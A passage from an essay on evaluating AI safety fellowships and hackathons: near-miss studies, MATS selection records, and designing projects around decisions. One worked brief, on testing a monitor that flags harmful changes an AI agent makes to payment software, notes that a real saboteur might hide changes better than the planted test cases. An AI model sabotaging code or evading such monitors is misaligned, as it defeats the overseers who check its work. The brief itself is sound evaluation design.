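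A study of past cohorts avoids these problems. It requires no randomisation, no mentor has to accept an unwanted fellow, and no cohort gets worse. It also needs no waiting period, because 18 months have already passed for everyone who applied before June 2025. Short timelines reduce the value of the answer, since fewer future cohorts can benefit from it. But MATS runs three cohorts a year, so a study that took a few months could still inform several of them.

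Kidd argued that MATS mainly speeds up careers. Thomas-Walters replied that this could make the study easier, because researchers can observe how long both fellows and applicants who narrowly missed selection take to find a first job.

In a retrospective study, a programme could analyse its own records privately and publish only a favourable result, which a randomised trial largely prevents. One participant in the discussion recommended publicly registering the definitions and analysis beforehand, and having someone who does not know who attended classify the outcomes. Many alumni list the fellowship on the same LinkedIn profile that shows their job, so someone else would have to remove that line first.

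An organiser from ML4Good raised a different problem. The fifteenth and sixteenth applicants may be nearly equal, but ML4Good runs its programme mostly for the best three participants, who it expects will often have more impact than the other twelve combined. A near-miss study would not compare those three with anyone like them. When another commenter made a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to find a job in AI safety without help, so the programme may change little for them. She accepted that her design measures the effect only near the admission cutoff. That helps a funder decide whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60, but is less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist.

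Her reply does not fully answer the objection, because a small effect on an exceptional applicant can outweigh a large effect on an average one. Suppose a fellowship raises a borderline applicant's chance of entering the field from 40% to 60%, and an exceptional applicant's from 90% to 95%. If the exceptional applicant would do 50 times as much good in the field, the expected gain from admitting them is 12.5 times as large.

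If organisers can't recognise future stars when they apply, some will be close to the admission line, and a large enough study would include them. LawrenceC's data suggest that early judgements often miss such people. The ML4Good organiser's experience suggests the opposite, since nobody admitted with a rating in the bottom tenth had ever turned out to be among the best.

### What near-miss studies found elsewhere

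Researchers have used this design on programmes that resemble fellowships. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent PhD graduates. The funder ranks applicants by review score and funds everyone above a line. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

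| Outcome | Just below the line | Just above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Within eight years, applicants who narrowly won the grant had received more than twice as much later grant funding as those who narrowly missed it, a difference of about €180,000. But publications and citations showed no jump at the funding cutoff. The grant helped winners' careers without measurably changing their research. A fellowship could likewise improve its alumni's job prospects without much changing the field's research.

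The Dutch study also shows why a near-miss comparison can overstate what a programme adds. Among those who applied for a mid-career grant, 25% of the narrow losers succeeded, compared with 44% of the narrow winners. That difference explains only part of the gap between the groups, and roughly a third to a half of the gap came from losers applying less often. Bol and colleagues found that this was not because losers had left academia or moved abroad, and suggest discouragement and a lack of resources as reasons. If MATS did not exist, nobody would be rejected by it, but a near-miss study would count any harm from rejection in MATS's favour, because that harm makes the comparison group look worse.

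The Dutch effect may also be unusually large. Across 14 grant programmes at six other funders in Europe and North America, 20% of narrow winners and 18% of narrow losers received later-career funding.

*Early-career setback and future career impact*, a study of US health research grants, found that applicants who narrowly missed funding later outperformed those who narrowly won it, although they had received about $290,000 less from the main funder in the first five years. One possible explanation is that only the strongest of those who missed kept competing, which would make the group look better than it was. A study of fellowships therefore has to follow everyone near the acceptance cutoff, including rejected applicants who gave up on AI safety.

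Fellowships also resemble business accelerators, which give groups of new companies money, office space and advice. In *The effects of business accelerators on venture performance*, Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2018) studied Start-Up Chile, a government programme that gives about $40,000 each to about 100 companies at a time. Companies can compete for extra support, called the entrepreneurship school in the paper, which consists of monthly meetings with staff and industry experts, introductions to investors and other prominent visitors, and publicity. About a fifth of those that compete receive it.

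In a simple comparison, companies that took part in the accelerator were 5.6 percentage points more likely to raise money than rejected applicants. This advantage disappeared among applicants ranked near the admission cutoff. The accelerator may simply have picked better companies, which is what Thomas-Walters suspects of MATS. But the evidence is imprecise because the government did not follow the ranking strictly. Ranking above the cutoff raised a company's chance of taking part by only about 16 percentage points, and the estimated effects varied in size and direction.

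The school seems to have raised a company's chance of securing further money by 21 percentage points and average fundraising from $37,000 to $112,000. These results rest on only 59 companies that received the schooling, and the fundraising effect is no longer statistically significant if one influential company is left out. Leatherbee was also on the accelerator's advisory board. Still, the study suggests that advice and contacts can matter more than money and office space, which for a fellowship would mean that the mentor matters more than the stipend. The school also gave companies prestige, so it is unclear from the study whether they learned something or just looked better to investors.

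Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee think borderline companies probably gained more from the school than the top scorers, who already had more of the skills it taught. For start-ups at least, that supports Thomas-Walters's view that a programme may change little for its most impressive applicants. Their experience collecting data also supports her, because 9% of applicants replied when they surveyed them all, so they relied mainly on what they could find online.

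### What MATS's selection records predict

No public study compares MATS fellows with applicants who narrowly missed admission, but selection records from May 2026 show how well MATS can predict which applicants will do well. The analysis of these records covers several cohorts and was meant to improve selection for autumn 2026.

MATS used the same coding test for its seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts. According to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, the test predicted admission fairly well. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70 to 78% of the time. But the scores did not predict how mentors rated fellows during the programme. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Each correlation covers only 57 to 71 fellows, but together they make a strong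 positive relationship among fellows unlikely.

The analysis recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight, which goes a little beyond the evidence because mentors rate only the people MATS admits. Height does little to predict who scores most in a professional basketball league, where nearly everyone is tall, but it still matters for getting into the league. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* acknowledges this problem in a similar comparison of 87 applicants who took an outside test. MATS has good reason to stop using the coding test to rank strong candidates, but it does not know what would happen if it admitted people who did badly on it.

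Combining the test with other information improved predictions of mentors' ratings somewhat. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* adds education, relevant experience and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence. According to its text, these features explain less than 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings, but its table gives 8%, 34% and 26% for the three cohorts. The sample sizes are also uncertain, because the table lists 57, 67 and 55 fellows, while MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives 37, 58 and 55 for the same calculation.

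Even the table's figures are probably too high to expect in future cohorts. With about 60 fellows, seven to nine random features would "explain" 11 to 17% of the variation on average. A standard correction for this reduces the three figures to roughly zero, 25% and 13%.

The ratings are a limited measure of research quality in any case. Mentors score fellows on subject skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single factor accounts for 60 to 69% of the variation in all four scores, compared with about 25% if the scores were unrelated. The paper attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every score. Strong fellows may also be better at all four, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

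Another possible measure is the research plan that fellows write during the programme. In MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, reviewers' scores for these plans correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06) and almost not at all with whether the fellow later published. Reviewers may have been looking for something different from what mentors valued, since the newest scoring system covers reducing AI risk. Or a plan may be a poor guide to the research that follows.

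Publication was easier to predict. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* finds that, when one fellow who later published was paired at random with one who did not, predictions from application data ranked the one who published higher 72 to 78% of the time. These predictions were tested on the same fellows used to develop them, as few as 21 in one cohort, so they would be less accurate for new applicants. In the two cohorts with reviewers' scores, the most useful predictor was the applicant's earlier publication record. This may show only that people who already publish tend to continue, with or without a fellowship.

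The records also bear on Kidd's claim that mentors' ratings of fellows have consistently improved. From the sixth to the ninth cohort, the average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 while applications to MATS increased. Ratings may have improved before the sixth cohort, or mentors may have come to expect more, but the records do not show that greater selectivity led to higher ratings.

This poor predictive power is useful for a near-miss study, which requires the order of applicants near the admission line to be close to random. It probably is if applications are a poor guide to how fellows will perform. The analysis calls fine ranking within the top fifth "largely guesswork", which also weakens the argument that organisers already know who will perform best.

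Judging by its selection records, MATS can probably screen out applicants who would struggle, but it cannot reliably pick the best of those who remain. None of its measures shows whether anybody used a fellow's work, so MATS would have to record which of its past results had been useful before it could select fellows who will produce useful research.

### A random sample of projects

A perfect study of careers could prove that a fellowship put 100 extra people into AI safety jobs, but it would not show whether any company, government or funder had acted on a fellow's findings. It would also count a fellow who left the field as a failure, even if that fellow had given a regulator the evidence that settled a decision.

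A study of results would have to sample projects instead of people. Several programmes could list every project that fellows started between January 2024 and June 2025, including unpublished ones. Researchers would draw 200 at random and sample hackathon reports separately, because a weekend report and a three-month project probably have very different chances of being used.

Two people would then score each project independently, using rules they had published beforehand. They would record each level separately, because a result can skip levels.

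| Level of uptake | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Published | A paper, report, dataset or tool that outsiders can obtain |
| Built on by other researchers | Later work by a different team that uses the method, data or result, beyond citing it |
| Used in practice | A document or a named user confirming use in an organisation's regular work |
| Shown to have changed a decision | A record of what the organisation intended beforehand, and evidence that the result changed it |

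Public documents would settle most of the first two levels. For the others, the researchers would have to ask mentors to name people who might have used the result, then ask those people. Some would not reply or could not discuss a private decision. The study should report these cases as unknown and give two rates, one assuming the result was used in none of them and one assuming it was used in all of them.

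A sample of 200 projects would give a reasonably precise answer. If ten had reached practical use, the estimated rate would be 5%, with a plausible range of about 3 to 9%. If none had changed a decision, the true rate would probably be below 1.5%. With no such case in a sample of 30, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

The study also needs a comparison group, because most research of any kind may go unused. The researchers could sample papers published in the same period by established staff at the mentors' organisations, and score them by the same rules. That sample would leave out abandoned staff projects, which would give the staff papers an advantage, so the fairest comparison would use only the fellows' published work.

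If each person spent five hours on each project, scoring the fellowship sample would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. A staff sample of the same size would take another 2,000 hours. AI tools could do much of the initial searching. Thomas-Walters used them that way for her audit, then checked every figure herself.

The answer could change what funders pay for. If organisations use fellows' papers about as often as staff papers, and the fellows' papers cost less, a funder could justify a fellowship by its results alone. If organisations use fellows' papers far less often, a funder would have to justify the fellowship by the people it trains.

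## How to design a short programme around a decision

There appears to be no public study comparing commissioned AI safety projects with projects that participants chose freely. The case for designing a programme around a decision therefore rests on traced examples, research on software hackathons and organisers' own accounts. For several design choices, organisers have to rely on judgement alone.

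### Choosing the question

An organiser should start by finding someone who has to make a decision. That person can explain what the options are, when the decision is due, what they would choose today and which result would change their mind. If no result would, a study is worth nothing to them and the organiser can drop the question.

The best evidence for this step comes from Microsoft's company hackathon, where both surviving projects continued because another group wanted them. The consultancy Version 1 describes a similar experience at a 150-person hackathon where public bodies supplied the problems beforehand. Several prototypes went back to those bodies, and some are becoming business cases. Version 1 believes this doesn't happen when teams invent their own problems on the morning of the event, though one hackathon can't prove that.

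The Federation of American Scientists' *Policy Sprint* shows how a policy programme can get much of this information from applicants. The federation offered $2,000 for each completed memo on fairness in AI. Applicants had to name a specific main audience in government, explain why that jurisdiction should act, list the existing laws and programmes, and justify acting now. They did not have to give the date of the decision or say what the official would otherwise do, which usually only the official can supply.

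Some useful questions are too dangerous for an open event. For their biosecurity hackathon, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues rejected proposed tracks that would have directly stress-tested biosafety measures.

### Matching the length to the question

A weekend suits a question when the data, tools and method already exist and only the measurement is missing. It also suits gathering reactions from many people, as when 40 researchers exposed unclear definitions in NIST's risk framework. Ten weeks is enough to run one controlled experiment and check it for mistakes. Four months allows time to collect new data, repeat the experiment on a second model or wait for an official to reply. These are untested rules of thumb.

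A short research programme needs time for checking results as well as producing them, so it may need to run longer than a hackathon for building prototypes. Prince and Josh, who ran a 12-hour AI security hackathon in London as interns at the start-up builder Entrepreneurs First, noticed diminishing returns in events much longer than that. But their teams were building prototypes, which can impress judges without being correct.

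Fellows on GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* spend two weeks working out which project would be most valuable and ten weeks carrying it out. If the organiser had a question ready, fellows could spend those two weeks on replication instead. But a question fixed months in advance may be out of date when the fellow arrives.

### Deciding who picks the project

When a mentor pitches the project, as at Anthropic, at least one person wants the answer. That may not be true when a fellow chooses the topic, as on GovAI's research track. But the mentor may want the answer for the next paper rather than for a decision.

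How well the person choosing knows the decision probably matters more. *The AI Hackathon Effect* (Polinsky, 2026) describes a hackathon at the software company DataGrail where employees without technical backgrounds worked on problems from their own jobs. Every group built a tool it could use afterwards. These participants could choose well because they were also the users. Most newcomers to AI safety have never taken part in a decision to release a model, so they need to hear from someone who has.

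A sensible compromise is to have users pitch more projects than the programme can take and let fellows choose among them. Fellows keep some freedom, and every project still has someone who wants the result.

### Fixing the measure and the stopping rule

Before work starts, the fellow and the decision-maker should write down what they will measure, how many tests they will run, and what result would lead to which choice. The decision-maker should set the threshold for choosing one option over another, because it depends on downsides the fellow may not know about. A fellow who picks the measure after seeing the data can often find one that makes the method look good. Epoch AI had trouble reweighting its human scores on FrontierMath, which shows why organisers should work out beforehand how they will convert an event's result into the number people need.

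The plan should include a stopping rule. A team that checks its results every day and stops as soon as they look good will report too many false successes. The team can safely stop early for failure once it can no longer meet the target.

Organisers also need a plan for negative results, which can be as useful to a decision-maker as positive ones. In a 2026 contest on predicting how neural networks behave from their internal structure, entrants could include negative results in their write-ups. But under the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 go to the method that most improves understanding, so a team with only a negative result has little chance of winning. An organiser could promise to publish every completed study in the same format and to award a prize for the best-run study, whatever it found.

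### Judging for use as well as novelty

Apart Research's published judging criteria vary between events. Judges at its 2026 biosecurity hackathon were to score novelty, impact, rigour and clarity. Judges at its Agent Security Hackathon considered whether a project advanced agent safety, whether it could make a world with superintelligence even slightly safer, and whether the team had done it well and made the code available. The Agent Security criteria put more weight on whether others can check the work. Neither set gives separate credit for a project that has a named user or delivers its results before a decision, and a careful replication of an earlier result would probably score badly on the biosecurity hackathon's novelty criterion.

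Bellingcat (2023), which investigates using public sources, chose judging criteria much closer to its own needs. Its judges considered how many kinds of investigation a tool could serve and whether it would save a researcher five minutes or five hours. They ignored code quality, documentation and visual polish. That is reasonable for a short event, although someone still has to document the tool before strangers can use it.

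Apart could keep its four criteria and split impact into two scores, one for how much the decision matters and one for who would use the result and by when. A judge can check the second with a phone call. Having users on the judging panel also helps. AI Safety México recruited a judge from the state government of Jalisco, which later engaged with the hackathon's work.

### Paying in stages and checking before anyone acts

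The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP Research Fellowship* pays its stipend in instalments as fellows reach milestones. That may work for a remote fellowship of five to ten hours a week. But a full-time fellow who has moved to another city has to pay rent even if the experiment fails, and so may rush to reach a milestone. It seems safer to guarantee the stipend and make extra compute or an extension depend on early results.

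Hackathons can also have stages. The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative's *BASIS Policy Hackathon* had an online round that ended on 1 February 2026 and an invitation-only final that began on 27 February. A gap of almost four weeks gives organisers time to check the first entries properly.

Before anyone acts on a positive result, a researcher from outside the team should repeat the study. The social science events are evidence that this is worth paying for, since checkers found coding errors in about a quarter of papers from leading journals. But teams that spent seven hours looking for known errors missed most of them. Rereading the first team's code is therefore likely to miss too much, so the second researcher should write a new test or collect new data.

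### Handing over the result

The decision-maker needs a memo of one or two pages with the result, the choice it supports and the main reason it could be wrong. The code should also work for someone who did not write it. *Judging Criteria*, a set of rules for a contest on tools that help people reason about evidence, suggests a demo that starts with one command and runs on a new machine within about five minutes.

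Presenting results to other researchers is easier to arrange than handing them to a decision-maker, but less likely to influence a decision. After Apart's January 2026 hackathon on AI manipulation, which drew more than 500 participants and 70 projects, the top teams could present posters at a workshop in Paris. The audience may have found the work useful, but nobody there had agreed to act on it.

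Before the project starts, a named person at the user organisation should agree to read the memo and report what happened. The organiser should record what that organisation currently intends to do, since nearly every traced case lacked this evidence. The agreement should also set a publication date and list any details that must stay private. Otherwise a change of leadership can leave the report unpublished, as may have happened to NIST's study of attacks on AI systems.

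### A completed question brief

Suppose an AI agent makes changes to a company's payment software. People review every change, which costs $1 million a year. The company is considering a monitor that would flag the most suspicious 10% of changes, and people would review only those. The company and all the numbers are invented, except the fellow's costs, which use Anthropic's 2026 rates.

| Item | Entry |
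|---|---|
| Decision-maker | The head of engineering |
| Options | Keep reviewing everything, or review only flagged changes |
| Date of decision | 14 May 2027 |
| Choice without a study | Keep reviewing everything |
| Project dates | 1 February to 9 April 2027, one fellow |
| Measure | How many of 200 planted harmful changes the monitor flags, with the alarm set to flag 10% of ordinary changes |
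| Result that would change the decision | 188 or more flagged, and a successful replication |
| Result that would leave it unchanged | 187 or fewer flagged |
| Stopping rule | Stop at the 13th miss, and never stop early for success |
| Plan for a negative result | Send the memo that week, then study what the monitor missed |
| Replication | Another researcher plants 100 new changes, and the monitor must flag at least 92 by 30 April |
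| Cost | $73,000, plus $15,000 for replication after a positive result |
| Handover | A two-page memo and working test code for the manager of the code-review team |

The threshold comes from the company's costs. The head of engineering thinks there is a 40% chance that the monitor catches 96% of harmful changes and a 60% chance that it catches only 90%. Switching to it would save $900,000 in a year if it catches 96%, but if it catches 90%, the damage from missed changes would exceed the savings by $1.5 million. Switching without a study therefore has an expected value of −$540,000.

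A monitor that catches 96% of harmful changes has a 94% chance of flagging at least 188 out of 200, while one that catches 90% has a 3% chance. If the company acts on the result, the study is worth about $310,000 before replication:

> 0.4 × 0.94 × $900,000 − 0.6 × 0.032 × $1,500,000 ≈ $310,000

With a 60% chance that the company acts on it, the value falls to $186,000. Leaving aside the mentor's time, the fellow's project is worth more than it costs if that chance is above about 24%.

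These calculations assume that the test works as intended. If a coding mistake gave the weaker monitor an extra 10% chance of passing, the company would lose another $90,000 on average, so it should pay $15,000 for a replication with new code. A monitor that catches 96% would pass the replication 98% of the time, and one that catches 90% would pass 32% of the time.

The stopping rule can save much of the testing. A monitor that catches only 80% of harmful changes would reach its 13th miss after about 65 tests, and the fellow could spend the remaining weeks finding out which kinds of changes it misses.

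The study would leave the decision unchanged about 60% of the time, which is no reason to cancel it. A real saboteur might still hide harmful changes better than the people who planted them for the study, and the brief can't rule that out.

### What AI agents change

Getting something to work used to take up most of a hackathon. Polinsky, who has organised and judged more than a dozen over 15 years, remembers crashed demos and teams that had only slides. At the two company hackathons Polinsky judged in spring 2026, every team had a working demo, and the best teams stood out by choosing the right problem. But a demo is a weaker test than a research result, because it can run perfectly and still give a wrong answer.

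Teams can also produce more with programming agents. Apache Texera (2026), an open-source data-analysis project, gave participants at a May hackathon Claude Code subscriptions, and the 23 participants made 35 submissions in 46 hours. In Bogotá a month later, 25 people submitted 11 projects. The comparison is loose because Texera's participants built data workflows, while the Bogotá teams wrote research reports.

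Judges' time does not grow in the same way. If three judges had each spent half an hour on every one of the 216 submissions to Apart's June 2026 hackathon, they would have needed 324 hours in total. Doubling the submissions would double the hours unless the judges read less carefully.

The same problem has reached scientific publishing. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced that the preprint server arXiv would limit each person to two papers a month from 1 October, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Monthly submissions had almost doubled in two years, from 20,569 to 40,363, and the September total generated nearly 9,000 support tickets. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), and a limit per person cannot stop growth that comes from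 more people submitting.

Avasthi (2026) rightly objects that arXiv's cap makes the amount of science entering the record depend on volunteers' time, when it should depend on how much science is being done. This is less of a concern for a hackathon organiser, because limiting each team to one entry of ten pages loses little when the team can publish its other work elsewhere.

Participants also have trouble checking their own work. Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026), in *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, interviewed four people from different teams at a two-day hackathon in September 2025. All four wanted to check AI output before using it, although no team had a rule about this. One, a software engineer working in data science, often could not tell whether the output was right. Another usually gave AI small tasks that were easy to review, but under time pressure let it write larger pieces of code.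 Four volunteers can't show how common these difficulties are, but newcomers to AI safety are likely to face both.

Experienced scientists also spend time checking AI's output. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science*, and respondents reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking AI's output. About 44% of all respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The survey recruited through online panels, so it may overrepresent frequent AI users, and Google, which led the study, sells AI.

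Many of those bottlenecks are in physical experiments, which most AI safety research does not need. Codreanu told Gamble for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that researchers in computational fields can test an idea without leaving the computer, though they still need computing power and good benchmarks. AI safety projects should therefore speed up more than biology projects, and checking should make up a larger share of the remaining work.

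Suppose a ten-week project now consists of six weeks of coding and writing and four weeks of choosing the question and checking the answer. If agents cut the coding and writing time by three-quarters, the project takes five and a half weeks, and choosing and checking account for 73% of it. A shorter project can meet more deadlines, but only if the organiser keeps the time for checking.

AI can help choose questions, but it can't replace the conversation with the decision-maker. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied messages from 1,819 scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists often had it propose broad directions, but they typically brought their own idea when developing a specific research question. An agent can suggest a hundred questions about monitors in a few minutes, but somebody has to tell it what a head of engineering privately plans to do in May.

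Organisers can adapt to this with a few changes:

- Give the question to an AI agent before recruiting anyone. Judges in the contest on reasoning tools compare each entry with what an agent produces alone, and an organiser can use the same comparison to avoid paying $73,000 for an answer that costs an afternoon.
- Have entrants disclose how they used AI and label any explanation they haven't checked, as the Alignment Research Center does. *Code for All* describes a contest that went further, and *Code for All* (2026) reports that entrants had to submit their full chat histories. Few judges could read all of those, but they would help with spot checks.
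- Stop new work on the last morning of a weekend event and have each team rerun another team's main result.
- Include a few minutes of questions in the judging, because a team that can't explain its method probably hasn't checked it.

Only the second of these comes from an AI safety contest, and none has evidence that it improves results.

### What designing for decisions costs

A programme built entirely from briefs would miss findings that nobody thought to look for. No company was likely to commission the study that led to the discovery of subliminal learning, which tested whether lists of numbers could pass on a fondness for owls. Requiring a measure and a threshold in advance also favours questions with predictable answers. About half the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said AI was already encouraging safer projects in their own work, and briefs could strengthen that tendency.

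The financial case for open-ended work depends on rare successes. The code-review project is worth $186,000 to its user. An open-ended project with a one-in-200 chance of a finding worth $50 million would be worth $250,000, but only $50,000 if the chance were one in 1,000. Nobody can estimate those chances well, so the disagreement between supporters of directed and open-ended research is hard to settle by calculation.

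A programme that depends on a sponsor may also avoid questions the sponsor dislikes. A company has little reason to commission a study that could delay its own product. Sponsors and organisers can narrow the work in good faith too. Prince and Josh required every project to contribute to AI safety and to have the potential to become a fast-growing business, because they believed safety needs more start-ups. A critique of a company's safety tests might have been more useful than any of the prototypes, but it would not have met the second condition. Several sponsors, independent judges and a guaranteed right to publish would reduce this problem but not remove it.

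A fellow who receives a finished brief also gets no practice in finding a good question, which is becoming a larger part of the job as agents take over the coding. Organisers who care mainly about teaching may want to restrict AI. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* explains that the hacking contest banned AI because it solves the puzzles too well and beginners lose the motivation to learn. *Can you feel the vibes?* (2025) is more hopeful about hackathons where novices have AI write their code and mentors help them, but considers it unclear whether people learn about technology that way.

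These costs are a good reason to keep some programmes open-ended, especially cheap early ones. At Apart's prices, a weekend hackathon for more than 300 people costs about a sixth as much as one ten-week place at Anthropic's rates. The organiser can afford many failures and can use the weekend to find questions that deserve a brief. It is more reasonable to expect someone to want the answer once a project needs a full-time fellow and a mentor. Fellowships meant to train people who will set their own research agendas are an exception, and GovAI's research track is plausibly one of them.

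How many places to leave open is a matter of judgement. A large programme could run both commissioned and open-ended projects and count how many results anyone uses within 18 months. If organisations used 15% of the commissioned results and 5% of the others, the programme would need about 140 projects of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Most programmes would need at least several years to run that many alone, so they would have to pool their records. They would also need to follow the open-ended projects for longer, because it may take years for anyone to use an unexpected finding.
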